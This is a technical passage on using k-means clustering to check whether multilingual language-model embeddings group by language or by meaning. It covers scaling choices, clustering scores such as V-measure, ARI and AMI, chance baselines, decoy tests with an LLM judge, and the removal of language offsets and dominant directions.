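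K-means also favors language over such properties when the languages form tight groups. Splitting two such languages explains all of the variation between them, while splitting a continuous property with the same variance explains 64% of its variation.

k-means implicitly assumes that clusters are equally spread out, because it places the boundary between two clusters halfway between their centroids. If the Spanish embeddings are much more spread out than the English ones, some Spanish sentences will fall on the English side and make the English cluster look partly mixed, although they may be no closer in meaning to their neighbours than any others. This could easily happen with a language that the model has seen little of. scikit-learn's *Demonstration of k-means assumptions* recommends a Gaussian mixture for groups with different shapes or spreads, because it estimates a shape for each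 group. With 2,048 dimensions, however, an unrestricted shape has about 2.1 million parameters per group, far too many to estimate from 2,008 sentences unless the number of dimensions is reduced first.

**Balanced languages.** Two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$ of the data, and centroids $d$ apart, contribute $p(1-p)d^2$ per vector to the variation. In the first version of the eight sentences, the languages are 6 units apart and contribute 9, while the topics are 4 apart and contribute 4. If we keep the same positions but make fewer than about one sentence in eight Spanish, the language contribution falls below 4. A topic split then explains more of the variation than a language split, even though the model hasn't changed. A balanced parallel corpus avoids this problem, but ordinary multilingual collections often don't.

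Researchers disagree somewhat about how much unequal group sizes harm k-means. Raykov and colleagues generated three well-separated groups with 69%, 29% and 2% of the data, and k-means failed to find them. According to the scikit-learn documentation, no theorem requires groups of similar size, and in its example k-means recovers groups of 500, 100 and 10 points when given more starts. Both can be right, depending on how far apart the groups are. For shares of 69%, 29% and 2%, merging the smallest group with the middle one and cutting the largest in half lowers $\varphi$ unless the smallest is more than about five standard deviations from its neighbour. Restarts are worth trying beyond that distance, because the correct grouping then has a lower $\varphi$ than this alternative. At shorter distances, more restarts would only make k-means more likely to return the wrong grouping.

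K-means squares distances, so outliers have a lot of influence on the clusters. In another of Raykov and colleagues' examples, four outliers spoiled the grouping because k-means used one of its three clusters on some of them. In a text corpus, plausible outliers include garbled lines, web addresses and very short sentences. Whole languages can be outliers too. Mathewson excluded six language varieties, including Tibetan and Sanskrit, because their tokens or vector lengths produced extreme values. A single-language cluster may therefore reflect poor tokenisation of that language more than any general separation between languages.

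**Distances in many dimensions.** The standard algorithm can also fail when good clusters exist and have the lowest $\varphi$. Each vector pulls the centroid of its own cluster slightly towards itself, because the centroid is an average that includes it. With few vectors and thousands of noisy dimensions, this pull can outweigh the real difference between the groups, so a vector in the wrong cluster stays there. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, prove that in extreme cases almost every starting partition is stable, so the algorithm returns the partition it started with.

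A variant by Hartigan corrects for each vector's pull on its own centroid. It moves one vector at a time, and for clusters of size $c$ it multiplies the squared distance to the vector's current centroid by $c/(c-1)$ and the squared distance to any other centroid by $c/(c+1)$. Lederman and colleagues tried both algorithms on 200 posts from two newsgroups, with 5,000 dimensions, and kept the best of 500 runs. The standard algorithm reached a $\varphi$ of 193.72. Hartigan's reached 193.46, only about 0.1% lower, but its agreement with the true groups was 0.54, twice the standard algorithm's 0.27, where 1 is perfect. With 1,000 posts from ten groups, the difference in agreement was smaller, with 0.31 for Hartigan's algorithm and 0.23 for the standard one.

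A test with 2,008 sentences and 2,048 dimensions is much less extreme than one with 200 posts and 5,000 dimensions, and a large language offset should be easy to find in either case. The danger is greater in small studies that use perhaps a hundred sentences and a large model. If the clusters in such a study match neither language nor topic, the algorithm may be the cause. In Lederman and colleagues' simulations, the standard algorithm did substantially better after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions with the most variance. But PCA may discard a small language offset. In the second version of the eight sentences, using PCA to keep two of the three dimensions would remove language entirely.

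k-means returns $k$ clusters from any data with at least $k$ distinct points, which Schubert says falsely suggests success. Criteria for choosing $k$ don't fully prevent this problem. On evenly spread points, the variance ratio criterion chose 9 clusters when the search went up to 10, and 20 when it went up to 25, although Schubert notes that the scores show these are poor results. A useful check is to run k-means on artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance as the embeddings. If the real clusters explain no more variation than the artificial ones, there is little reason to treat them as separate groups.

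### Standardising and normalising

Researchers often rescale data before clustering, usually because the variables have different units. *Improving cluster recovery with feature rescaling factors* (2020) gives the example of people's weights in kilograms and heights in metres, where weight dominates only because its numbers vary more. The usual remedy is to convert each variable to z-scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

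Standardising the coordinates would be a bad idea for the eight sentences, because it removes the difference in size that the test is meant to detect. The standard deviations of the three coordinates are 3, 2 and 1, and dividing by them turns the box into a cube. The total variation is then 24, and splitting by language, topic or sentence leaves 16 in each case. The three groupings are tied, so which one k-means returns depends on the starting centroids.

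Real embeddings rarely store language in a single coordinate, so z-scores usually have a smaller effect. But sphering (also called whitening) rescales along every direction and would produce the same tie however the box was rotated. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) suggests that comparable values in the same units can be a reason not to standardise. This applies fairly well to the dimensions of an embedding, since they all come from the same layer. But a few dimensions sometimes have such large values that they dominate every distance, so it is worth running the test both with and without standardising.

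Z-scoring also tends to down-weight dimensions that separate groups. *Recovering the number of clusters in data sets with noise features* (2016) explains that it favours variables with a single peak. A coordinate with tight groups at −3 and 3 has a standard deviation of 3, so its values shrink to a third, while a single-peaked coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 keeps its size. *Pooled variable scaling for cluster analysis* (2019) instead divides each variable by the spread within the groups that k-means finds in that variable alone, which preserves the gaps between groups. In multilingual embeddings, this would probably strengthen the language split if language produces the clearest gaps.

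Scaling each vector to length one can also reverse the result. Suppose that two English sentences lie at $(24, 7)$ and $(24, -7)$, the first about football and the second about cooking, and that their Spanish translations point in the same directions but are twice as long, at $(48, 14)$ and $(48, -14)$. The within-cluster sum of squares is 490 when the vectors are split by language and 625 when they are split by topic, so k-means groups the raw vectors by language. After scaling, each sentence coincides with its translation, so the sum for the topic split falls to zero and k-means groups the vectors by topic.

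The result can also depend on whether we subtract the overall mean before or after scaling the vectors to length one. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the distances between vectors, so by itself it has no effect on k-means. But it does change their directions, which changes the result of scaling them afterwards. If we subtract the mean, $(36, 0)$, before scaling the four vectors, the language split leaves a within-cluster sum of squares of about 1.7 and the topic split about 2.4, so k-means groups them by language again. Embeddings often lie in a narrow cone far from the origin, where the order could matter a good deal, so a study should state which order it used.

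## Scoring the clusters and reading their members

k-means returns a cluster number for every vector. To find out what the clusters follow, we count how many vectors in each cluster carry each label, once for language and once for content. For the first version of the eight sentences ($a=3$, $t=2$, $s=1$) with $k=4$, the two tables side by side are:

| Cluster | English | Spanish | Football | Cooking |
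|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With four clusters, the counts are enough. But 14 clusters and seven topics give 98 counts, and comparing many layers or models requires condensing each table into a few numbers.

### The scores

Suppose there are $N$ vectors, and let $n_{rj}$ be the number in cluster $r$ with label $j$. Cluster $r$ has $a_r$ members, and $b_j$ vectors have label $j$.

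**Purity** is the share of vectors that carry the most common label in their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_r \max_j n_{rj}$$

Purity is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. Splitting a cluster never lowers it, and it reaches 1 when every vector has its own cluster. It can't fall below the share of the most common label, so with two balanced languages the worst possible score is 0.5. Purity also ignores how a cluster's remaining members are divided among the other labels. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) compares two groupings in which three of every cluster's five members belong to one class. Both have a purity of 0.6, although the other two members of each cluster share a class in one grouping and come from different classes in the other.

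Rosenberg and Hirschberg's own scores use entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about the label of a randomly chosen vector. Write $Y$ for the labels and $K$ for the clusters. The uncertainty before and after learning the vector's cluster is

$$H(Y)=-\sum_j \frac{b_j}{N}\log\frac{b_j}{N},\qquad H(Y\mid K)=-\sum_{r,j}\frac{n_{rj}}{N}\log\frac{n_{rj}}{a_r}$$

**Homogeneity** is the proportion of the uncertainty about labels that the clusters remove. **Completeness** is the same thing with labels and clusters exchanged, and **V-measure** is their harmonic mean:

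$$h=1-\frac{H(Y\mid K)}{H(Y)},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(K\mid Y)}{H(K)},\qquad V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Homogeneity is 1 when no cluster mixes labels, and completeness is 1 when no label is spread over several clusters. Putting everything in one cluster gives perfect completeness but zero homogeneity, while giving each vector its own cluster gives perfect homogeneity but usually poor completeness. The two groupings with a purity of 0.6 have different V-measures, 0.14 and 0.39. According to scikit-learn's documentation, V-measure is the same as normalised mutual information (NMI) when NMI is normalised by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies, so papers may report the same quantity under either name.

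The **adjusted Rand index** (ARI) looks at pairs of vectors. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster, $B$ the number that share a label, $T$ the number that share both, and $M=N(N-1)/2$ the number of all pairs. If clusters and labels were unrelated, we would expect about $AB/M$ pairs to share both, and the index measures how far $T$ exceeds that:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{T-AB/M}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/M}$$

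**Adjusted mutual information** (AMI) applies the same correction to the information that clusters and labels share, $I=H(Y)-H(Y\mid K)$, where $E[I]$ is its average over random groupings with the same cluster sizes:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12\big(H(Y)+H(K)\big)-E[I]}$$

Both adjusted scores are 1 for a perfect match and average 0 for random groupings, and they can be negative.

*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unequal and some are small. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (Gates, 2025) explains that ARI counts every pair equally, so large clusters dominate it because they contain most of the pairs. Mutual information compares each count with the count expected by chance, which makes it more sensitive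 to a small cluster that closely matches a small label. In a balanced parallel corpus, every language has the same number of sentences, so ARI works well for language labels. Topics are seldom so even, so AMI is usually better for them.

### Why language and topic tie

Here are the scores for the four clusters above. The last column uses a third set of labels, for whether the sentence is a question or a statement:

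| Score | Language | Topic | Question or statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Homogeneity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Completeness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| V-measure | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| ARI | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| AMI | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.40 |

For example, four of the 28 pairs share a cluster, 12 share a language, and four share both. We would expect $4 \times 12/28 = 1.71$ pairs to share both by chance, so the ARI for language is $(4-1.71)/(8-1.71)=0.36$.

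Language and topic tie, even though the languages lie 6 units apart and the topics only 4, because the scores depend only on which vectors share a cluster, and these clusters separate both properties perfectly. If we know a sentence's cluster, we know its language and topic, but if we know only its language or only its topic, two clusters remain possible. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) describes the same asymmetry with towns and countries: we can infer a person's country from their town, but not their town from their country. The larger gap between languages affects the scores at $k=2$, where V-measure is 1 for language and 0 for topic.

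A more serious limitation is that the topic score can be the same for two models that group languages differently. In the second version of the eight sentences ($a=1$, $t=2$, $s=3$), each of the four clusters contains a sentence and its translation, so every cluster now includes both languages. The topic scores are still 0.67 for V-measure and 0.36 for ARI. A study that reported only these scores would miss the difference between the models that the test is meant to find.

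So we also need to measure how much each cluster mixes languages. If language $j$ makes up a share $p_{rj}$ of cluster $r$, and the corpus has $L$ languages, a suitable measure is

$$m_r=-\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_j p_{rj}\log p_{rj}$$

The mixing score $m_r$ is 0 for a cluster with one language and 1 for a cluster with equal shares of all of them. In a balanced corpus, the average of $m_r$ weighted by cluster size equals 1 minus the homogeneity for language, so homogeneity already summarises the mixing. But very different clusterings can have the same average. With English and Spanish, a homogeneity of 0.5 could mean that half the vectors are in evenly mixed clusters and half in single-language clusters, or that every cluster is split 89% to 11%. The first model would appear to share only some content across languages, while the second would appear to keep the languages mostly apart everywhere.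 Listing $m_r$ for each cluster distinguishes these cases.

A cruder approach is to count the languages in each cluster. *MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga, 2025) does this for the reference groups in three collections of fact-checked claims, where each group contains claims about the same fact. In the smallest collection, 134 of 192 groups contain more than one language, and those groups average 3.8 languages each. These counts describe the data well, but they would overstate mixing in k-means clusters, because a cluster of 99 English sentences and one Spanish sentence would count as multilingual.

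With a parallel corpus, we can test this even more directly by measuring the share of sentences that fall in the same cluster as their translation. This share is 0 in the first version of the eight sentences and 1 in the second. With $k$ clusters of equal size, two unrelated sentences would share a cluster about $1/k$ of the time, so the chance rate for 14 clusters is about 7%.

### What chance would produce

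Purity and V-measure can be high even for clusters unrelated to the labels. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) tested whether related languages have similar embeddings. They grouped the language centroids with hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point alone and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. They stopped when there were as many groups as language families in the data. Scored against those families, the groups had an average V-measure across layers of 82.4 out of 100 for mBERT and 69.3 for XLM-R.

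XLM-R scored 69.3, only about 7 points above the random baseline of 62.1, while mBERT scored about 20 points above it. If we rescale the scores so that the baseline is 0 and a perfect match is 100, mBERT gets 54 and XLM-R gets 19. The paper reports the baseline's average but not its spread, so it is hard to know whether XLM-R's lead over the baseline is more than luck.

Libovický and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models comes from training. mBERT was also trained to predict whether two sentences were adjacent in a text, and knowing their language helps with that. A version of mBERT with further training to hide the language from a classifier still scored 80.6, but this training had barely reduced the language information in mean-pooled embeddings. None of these figures shows whether sentences group by language or meaning, because each language was a single point, so no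 sentence could be grouped with its translation.

Random clusters tend to get a higher V-measure when there are more of them. Scikit-learn's *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation* scores random groupings of 1,000 items against ten random classes. V-measure rises steadily as the number of clusters grows from 2 to 100, while ARI and AMI stay around 0. According to the library's documentation, this problem can be ignored with more than 1,000 items and fewer than ten clusters. If the 2,008 English and Spanish vectors from SIB-200 were split evenly among seven topics, random clusters would get a V-measure of about 0.01 at $k=14$ but about 0.3 with 1,004 clusters of two.

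A grouping with too many clusters can even get a higher V-measure than a good one. *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure* (Reichart and Rappoport, 2009) compares two groupings of 100 items from ten equal classes. The first has ten clusters of ten, each with seven members from the same class, and gets a V-measure of 0.587. The second puts every item in its own cluster and gets 0.667, although all 30 people surveyed preferred the first. ARI matches their preference, at 0.41 for the first grouping and 0 for the second.

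The problem also appears in real multilingual data. Panchendrarajan and colleagues clustered about 85,300 claims in 78 languages, using BGE-M3 embeddings and several algorithms. One of them, OPTICS, got a V-measure of 0.807 but an ARI of 0.001 and an AMI of 0.221. Since AMI is V-measure corrected for chance, we can calculate from these two scores that random clusters of the same sizes would have had a V-measure of about 0.75. The reference groups averaged fewer than three claims, and almost any fine grouping gets a high V-measure when the reference groups are that small.

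### Shuffling the labels

One can find the chance level for any score by keeping the clusters fixed, shuffling the labels at random, and recomputing the score. After perhaps a thousand shuffles, the average score is the baseline, and the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels shows how easily chance could have produced the real score.

The eight sentence vectors can be labeled as four English and four Spanish in only 70 ways, so we can list them all. The average V-measure across these labelings is 0.29, and six of them (about 9%) match the observed 0.67. Even a perfect separation of languages is therefore weak evidence with so few sentences.

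ARI and AMI already subtract the average of such shuffles, but they don't show the spread. They also treat all vectors as independent, which is wrong for a parallel corpus. If a sentence and its translation always share a cluster, their matching topic labels count as one observation, not two. A better test shuffles topics between whole sentences, so that all translations of a sentence keep the same topic, and shuffles languages only among the versions of each sentence. In the eight-sentence example, four of the 16 possible language assignments then separate the languages perfectly, so the chance of perfect separation by luck is 25%, not 9%.

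Shuffling keeps the cluster sizes fixed. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object that k-means fixes only the number of clusters, and that their sizes can vary a lot between runs. They show that assuming a different kind of randomness can change which groupings look most similar. This matters more for ranking models whose clusters have very different sizes than for testing whether one set of clusters matches the languages better than chance. Researchers who rank such models should state which kind of randomness they assumed.

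Even AMI is unreliable for choosing $k$. *FastAMI* (2023) notes that when the labels are fixed, AMI still favours groupings with more clusters. Romano and colleagues recommend dividing the difference between the score and its chance average by the standard deviation under chance, which reduces this bias, especially in small datasets. Reporting results for every $k$ in a range fixed in advance avoids having to choose one.

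### Restarts and resampling

A good score from one run may not be repeatable. One check is to run k-means from many starting points and compare the groupings with each other, using ARI or AMI with one grouping in place of the labels. V-measure is unsuitable because it can be high for two unrelated groupings with many clusters.

Comparing only the label scores can miss a change in the clusters. In the first version of the eight sentences at $k=3$, V-measure is 0.80 for language and 0.40 for topic whichever language k-means splits by topic, but the ARI between the two groupings is only 0.30.

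Restarts show only whether the algorithm is consistent on the same data. To see whether the result depends on the particular sentences, one can cluster random subsets containing, say, 80% of the sentences and compare the groupings on the vectors that two subsets share. Each sentence should be kept or dropped together with all its translations, so that the corpus stays parallel. The spread of the scores across subsets also gives a rough idea of their uncertainty.

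Stable clusters aren't necessarily real groups, since k-means can split a single stretched cloud of vectors the same way nearly every time. Silhouette scores compare each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so they measure separation but don't show what the clusters mean.

### Reading the members

The scores can only detect properties that someone has labelled. In the second version of the eight sentences with $k=2$, the clusters score 0 for both language and topic, but reading a few members would show that the clusters separate questions from statements.

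The members nearest a cluster's centroid are usually the most alike, so reading only these makes almost any cluster look coherent. Members at the edge, where another centroid is nearly as close, show which other kinds of sentences the cluster borders on. A random sample is the best guide to the cluster as a whole. Reading ten members of each sample is a reasonable start, as long as the reader judges them before learning which sample is which.

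Readers should also not know which language each sentence was written in, because someone who expects semantic clusters may look harder for a common topic in a mixed-language cluster. Removing the labels isn't enough, since readers can still recognize Spanish text. With a parallel corpus, the simplest solution is to show the English version of every sentence, and to show it only once if both versions are in the cluster. Other collections need machine translation, which can add errors and reduce differences in style.

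Translation can also hide why sentences were clustered together. They may share a spelling, a missing full stop or an unusual script, and some of these disappear in English. Readers should therefore look at the original sentences after writing down what the translations have in common.

Panchendrarajan and colleagues read some of their misplaced claims in English translation and found errors that no score would explain. One cluster combined two different claims about Maduro, "Maduro has threatened to send missiles to Spain" and a claim that he had asked Brazil's military to overthrow Bolsonaro. A topic label such as "politics" would have hidden this error. The embeddings also separated a report that Tedros Adhanom had been arrested from one that the head of the WHO had been arrested, although Tedros is the head of the WHO.

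### Decoy clusters

People can find patterns in almost any list of sentences. To guard against this, a judge in a decoy test tries to tell a real cluster from a set of examples drawn from many clusters. If the judge can't, the theme someone found in the real cluster is probably imaginary.

One such test used k-means to cluster vectors from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. Each vector represented a single token in context, not a whole sentence. The clustering began with 64 groups and split them repeatedly until there were 2,048. In each trial, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw two sets of 20 text snippets, each snippet with one token marked. The real set contained the 20 best-matching examples from one cluster, and the decoy contained one example from each of 20 other clusters. Across 500 trials at each level of splitting, the judge identified the real set about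 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that the centres of the clusters share a recognisable property, but it doesn't establish that the property is meaning. Several clusters consisted of uses of the word "in", and a judge could recognise such a set by seeing the same marked word 20 times. The decoys were also very mixed, so any shared property would identify the real set. A judge shown 20 Spanish sentences beside 20 sentences in various languages would choose correctly without understanding any of them.

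The choice of examples probably raised the result too. With 64 clusters, the best 20 examples were about the top 0.01% of those available. The same judge scored about 79% on features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks each vector down into many features). But there the 20 examples were roughly half of those available and included many weak ones, so the gap between 97% and 79% doesn't show that k-means finds more coherent properties.

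For multilingual sentences, a fairer test would use random members of the cluster and decoys with the same mix of languages and similar sentence lengths. Translating all the sentences into English would keep the judge from relying on language. Taking decoys from the nearest other cluster would make the test harder, since the judge might have to distinguish football from tennis. Researchers should report results for single-language and mixed-language clusters separately, because a cluster of only Spanish sentences about cooking could pass all of these tests.

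### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in any report of the test:

- the model, layer and pooling method, and any scaling or centring by language
- the number of sentences in each language, and where the translations and content labels came from
- the range of $k$, the number of starts, and the agreement between runs and between subsets
- homogeneity, completeness and an adjusted score at each $k$, for language and content separately
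- the average and spread of the same scores with shuffled labels
- the language shares of every cluster, and how often translations share a cluster
- how the researchers chose the members they read, what they hid from the judges, and how the judges did on decoys

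## Language offsets and dominant directions

A language offset can determine which clusters k-means returns, and so can a direction that has little to do with language or meaning. Both occur in real models, and researchers have ways to measure and remove them.

### Subtracting the language centroids

The simplest account of how a model represents language is that it adds nearly the same vector to the embedding of every sentence in a given language. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, call this a constant shift. Function words and other very frequent features of a language occur in most of its sentences, so their effect remains when we average the embeddings. Whatever varies between sentences, including most of the meaning, should average out. If this account is right, nearly all the language information is in the language offset, and centring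 by language should remove it.

Libovický and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of centring on sentence retrieval, using 3,000 sentences in six languages and measuring how often a sentence's nearest vector in another language was its translation. Centring raised accuracy from .776 to .838 for mean-pooled mBERT embeddings and from .883 to .923 for XLM-R. The effect on k-means could be much larger, because this retrieval task tests weak alignment, which an offset often hardly affects.

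They also fitted a linear map from each language's embeddings to the English ones, using between 500 and 3,000 translation pairs. This raised accuracy to .983 for mBERT and .996 for XLM-R. The languages' embeddings therefore differ by more than a shift, but rotating and stretching the space can correct most of the remaining difference.

The other test was language identification. A linear classifier trained on mean-pooled mBERT embeddings recognised 73 languages with an accuracy of .960. Centring reduced the accuracy to .853, still far above the .014 or so expected from guessing. At face value, most of the language information survives centring.

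The .853 is odd, though, because a linear classifier trained with the usual loss can do no better than ignore its input if all languages have exactly the same mean. With the static word embeddings that the study included for comparison, accuracy on 44 languages did fall to chance, from 99.5% to 2.3%. The centroids subtracted from the mBERT embeddings may therefore have differed slightly from the true means, leaving small offsets for the classifier to use. The 2019 version of the study reported a fall from .919 to .285 on a similar test, so the result seems sensitive to the details of the procedure.

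Exact centring only makes the means equal. Languages can still differ in how spread out their embeddings are, or in the directions along which content varies. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) lists methods that go further, such as equalising the variances or removing a whole subspace for language, but these also risk removing more of the meaning.

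Models probably differ in how much of the difference between languages is a plain offset. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) finds that different languages occupy similar regions in XLM-R once their means coincide. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026), centring nearly eliminated retrieval errors in two recent models that process both images and text. The share of English sentences whose nearest neighbour was the correct translation rose from .9709 to .9998 in one model and from .9638 to .9997 in the other. The study estimated the centroids from 2,085 items and measured retrieval on 2,061 others, so the gain wasn't an artefact of centring the test items on their own means.

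### Language-dependent dimensions in topic models

Work on topic models is more similar to the k-means test. In *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) embedded documents in two languages, grouped them with k-means and listed the most characteristic words of each cluster. They used 163,150 pairs of English and Chinese thesis abstracts, about 97,000 English and Chinese news items, and 50,000 English and Japanese product reviews.

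To find out which dimensions depended on language, they compared the average value of each dimension in the two languages with a t-test. Several dimensions differed sharply. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the matrix of embeddings as

$$E = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ give each document's position along a set of perpendicular directions, and $\Sigma$ gives the size of each direction. Two remedies, SVD-LR and u-SVD, start from the 100 largest directions. SVD-LR deletes the direction along which the languages' average positions differ most. u-SVD leaves out $\Sigma$, which gives every direction equal weight and prevents a large language direction from dominating the distances.

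Without either remedy, the topics split by language. BERTopic, a topic-modelling program, returned one cluster of thesis abstracts with the words "firm", "market", "return" and "investor", and another with the Chinese words for "market", "return", "investment" and "stock". After u-SVD, one cluster contained "market", "return" and "stock" in both languages. The two results also come from different clustering methods, because BERTopic uses HDBSCAN by default.

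The scores are easier to compare because they all use k-means with 50 clusters. Chang and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how often a cluster's top words in one language and its top words in the other appear in matching texts. With embeddings from Cohere's multilingual model, the thesis abstracts scored −0.251 after ordinary SVD and 0.179 after SVD-LR. These runs differ in only one direction out of 100. We would expect this if language were mostly an offset, since the offset between two languages lies along a single direction.

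On mBERT embeddings, SVD-LR didn't help (−0.149, against −0.117 with ordinary SVD), and u-SVD reached only 0.001. Chang and colleagues suggest that mBERT's cross-lingual ability is too limited. But they used its CLS vector, and this choice may partly explain the poor results. In a retrieval test by Libovický and colleagues, the CLS vector matched translations less accurately than the mean-pooled vector (0.639 against 0.776).

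u-SVD also did worse when they kept more directions, because it gives the smallest and noisiest directions the same weight as the largest. SVD-LR was more stable, and it seems the better choice for checking whether language alone is responsible for the clusters.

### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Anisotropy, like language, can dominate the distances between embeddings. Embeddings are anisotropic if they lie in a narrow cone, with most of their variance in a few directions. Researchers often measure this by the average cosine similarity of random pairs of sentences, which is near 0 if the vectors point in all directions equally. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) reports averages of 0.92 for XLM-R, 0.73 for mBERT and 0.35 for a version of XLM-R trained on translations to produce sentence embeddings.

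A single outlier dimension, whose values are consistently several times larger than the typical spread across dimensions, can cause much of the average similarity between embeddings. In XLM-R, dimension 588 alone contributed 0.77 of the average similarity of 0.92.

But a high average cosine doesn't necessarily cause problems for k-means. If a dimension has the value 15 in every embedding, it makes all the vectors point in similar directions but adds nothing to the distances between them, so it doesn't affect k-means on the raw vectors. The more a dimension varies, the more it contributes to those distances. A better warning sign is that a few principal components (the perpendicular directions found by PCA) account for most of the variance.

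The first token may be one source of a varying direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that in nearly all the language models it examined, the first token has very large values in the middle layers, whatever the token means. Full stops and line breaks can have a similar effect. Mean pooling divides this spike by the number of tokens, so a spike of 2,000 units would contribute 200 to the embedding of a ten-token sentence but 50 to that of a forty-token one. If other differences between sentences are only a few tens of units, k-means will separate short sentences from long ones.

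The first token's effect on the average could also look like a language difference, because some languages need many more tokens than others for the same sentence. A simple check is to leave the first token out of the average and run k-means again.

Removing dominant directions often helps match translations. In XLM-R, zeroing dimension 588 raised retrieval accuracy from 50.4% to 53.0%, and zeroing 18 large dimensions raised it to 60.1%. Whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions, raised it to 70.0%. The model trained on translations scored 85.2% with no adjustment. Whitening raised this only to 87.4% and made the model slightly worse at judging how similar two sentences are.

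Whitening embeddings routinely before clustering would be a mistake. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites earlier work showing that more isotropic embeddings don't necessarily cluster better, and that isotropy trades off against clear clusters. This makes sense because well-separated groups create directions with high variance, so a dominant direction may be the topic difference that the test is meant to detect.

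### Comparing four measures of sharing

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined how dominant directions affect measures of what languages share. They applied four measures to 21 models from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3), using 1,012 parallel sentences in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

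- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the pattern of distances among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations.
- **Average neuron correlation (ANC)** takes each dimension, correlates its values for sentences with its values for their translations, and averages the absolute correlations.
- **Gaussian-mixture dominance ($\lambda$)** fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language's tokens and reports the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
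- **Interlingual local overlap (ILO)** finds each token's five nearest neighbours. It combines the share of tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours and the share of other languages that appear in any neighbour set.

Shani and Basirat (2025) introduced the Gaussian measure in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* to test whether models process other languages through a dominant one such as English. For each layer of mGPT and BLOOM, they used PCA to keep 98% of the variance and fitted one Gaussian per language to tokens from 100 parallel sentences in nine languages. Only a small fraction of tokens showed signs of dominance, and the tokens that fell in another language's Gaussian were spread over several languages rather than concentrated in one.

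To see which measure predicts something useful, Holmström and colleagues trained each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in the other languages. The average result is the model's transfer score. These are the figures for five of the models, with the last column giving the number of principal components needed for 98% of the variance:

| Model | $\lambda$ | ILO | Transfer score | Components |
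|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | .03 | .15 | .41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | .03 | .44 | .55 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | .79 | .40 | .60 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | .89 | .70 | .65 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | .90 | .63 | .67 | 2 |

OPT was trained mostly on English and XGLM on 30 languages, yet both have a $\lambda$ of 0.03. Holmström and colleagues explain that neither model has a low-dimensional plane for the Gaussians to fit, so $\lambda$ stays near zero by construction.

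Each cloud is fitted to 10,000 tokens, and the measure then scores those same tokens, which can make identical distributions look separate. Suppose all ten languages had the same Gaussian distribution in 1,702 dimensions. A token's squared distance from the centre of its own language's cloud, scaled by the cloud's shape, would average about 1,700. Its distance from another language's cloud would average about 2,050, because that cloud wasn't fitted to it. Nearly every token would then seem to belong to its own language, and $\lambda$ would be close to zero.

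The high values are misleading too. In BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, PCA kept only two components, the minimum the procedure allows. At the layers where $\lambda$ was high, probes predicted the language no better than chance from the kept components, but with 96–99% accuracy from the discarded ones. If ten languages are indistinguishable, a token fits its own cloud best about one time in ten, so $\lambda$ should be about .90, which is almost exactly what Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B scored. Their languages overlap in the two largest directions, but the models still represent the language of each token.

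ILO had the highest rank correlation with transfer across the 21 models, at 0.90, compared with 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for $\lambda$ and 0.14 for CKA. It was also the only measure whose correlation persisted among models of the same family. This is probably because ILO uses all the dimensions and depends only on close neighbours. Tokens that are similar along the dominant directions can still differ along the smaller ones, and those differences then determine which tokens are nearest.

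The evidence for ILO comes from 21 models in only five families, and among the five XGLM models ILO's correlation with transfer was −0.10. ILO also doesn't measure whether neighbours have related meanings, so a comma surrounded by commas from other languages counts as much towards sharing as a word surrounded by its translations.

### How far the finding applies to k-means

K-means was not among the four measures, so whether it fails in the same way can only be inferred. It shares part of the problem with $\lambda$. K-means keeps every direction, but directions with large variance influence the clusters much more, and with few clusters this can have nearly the same effect as discarding the rest.

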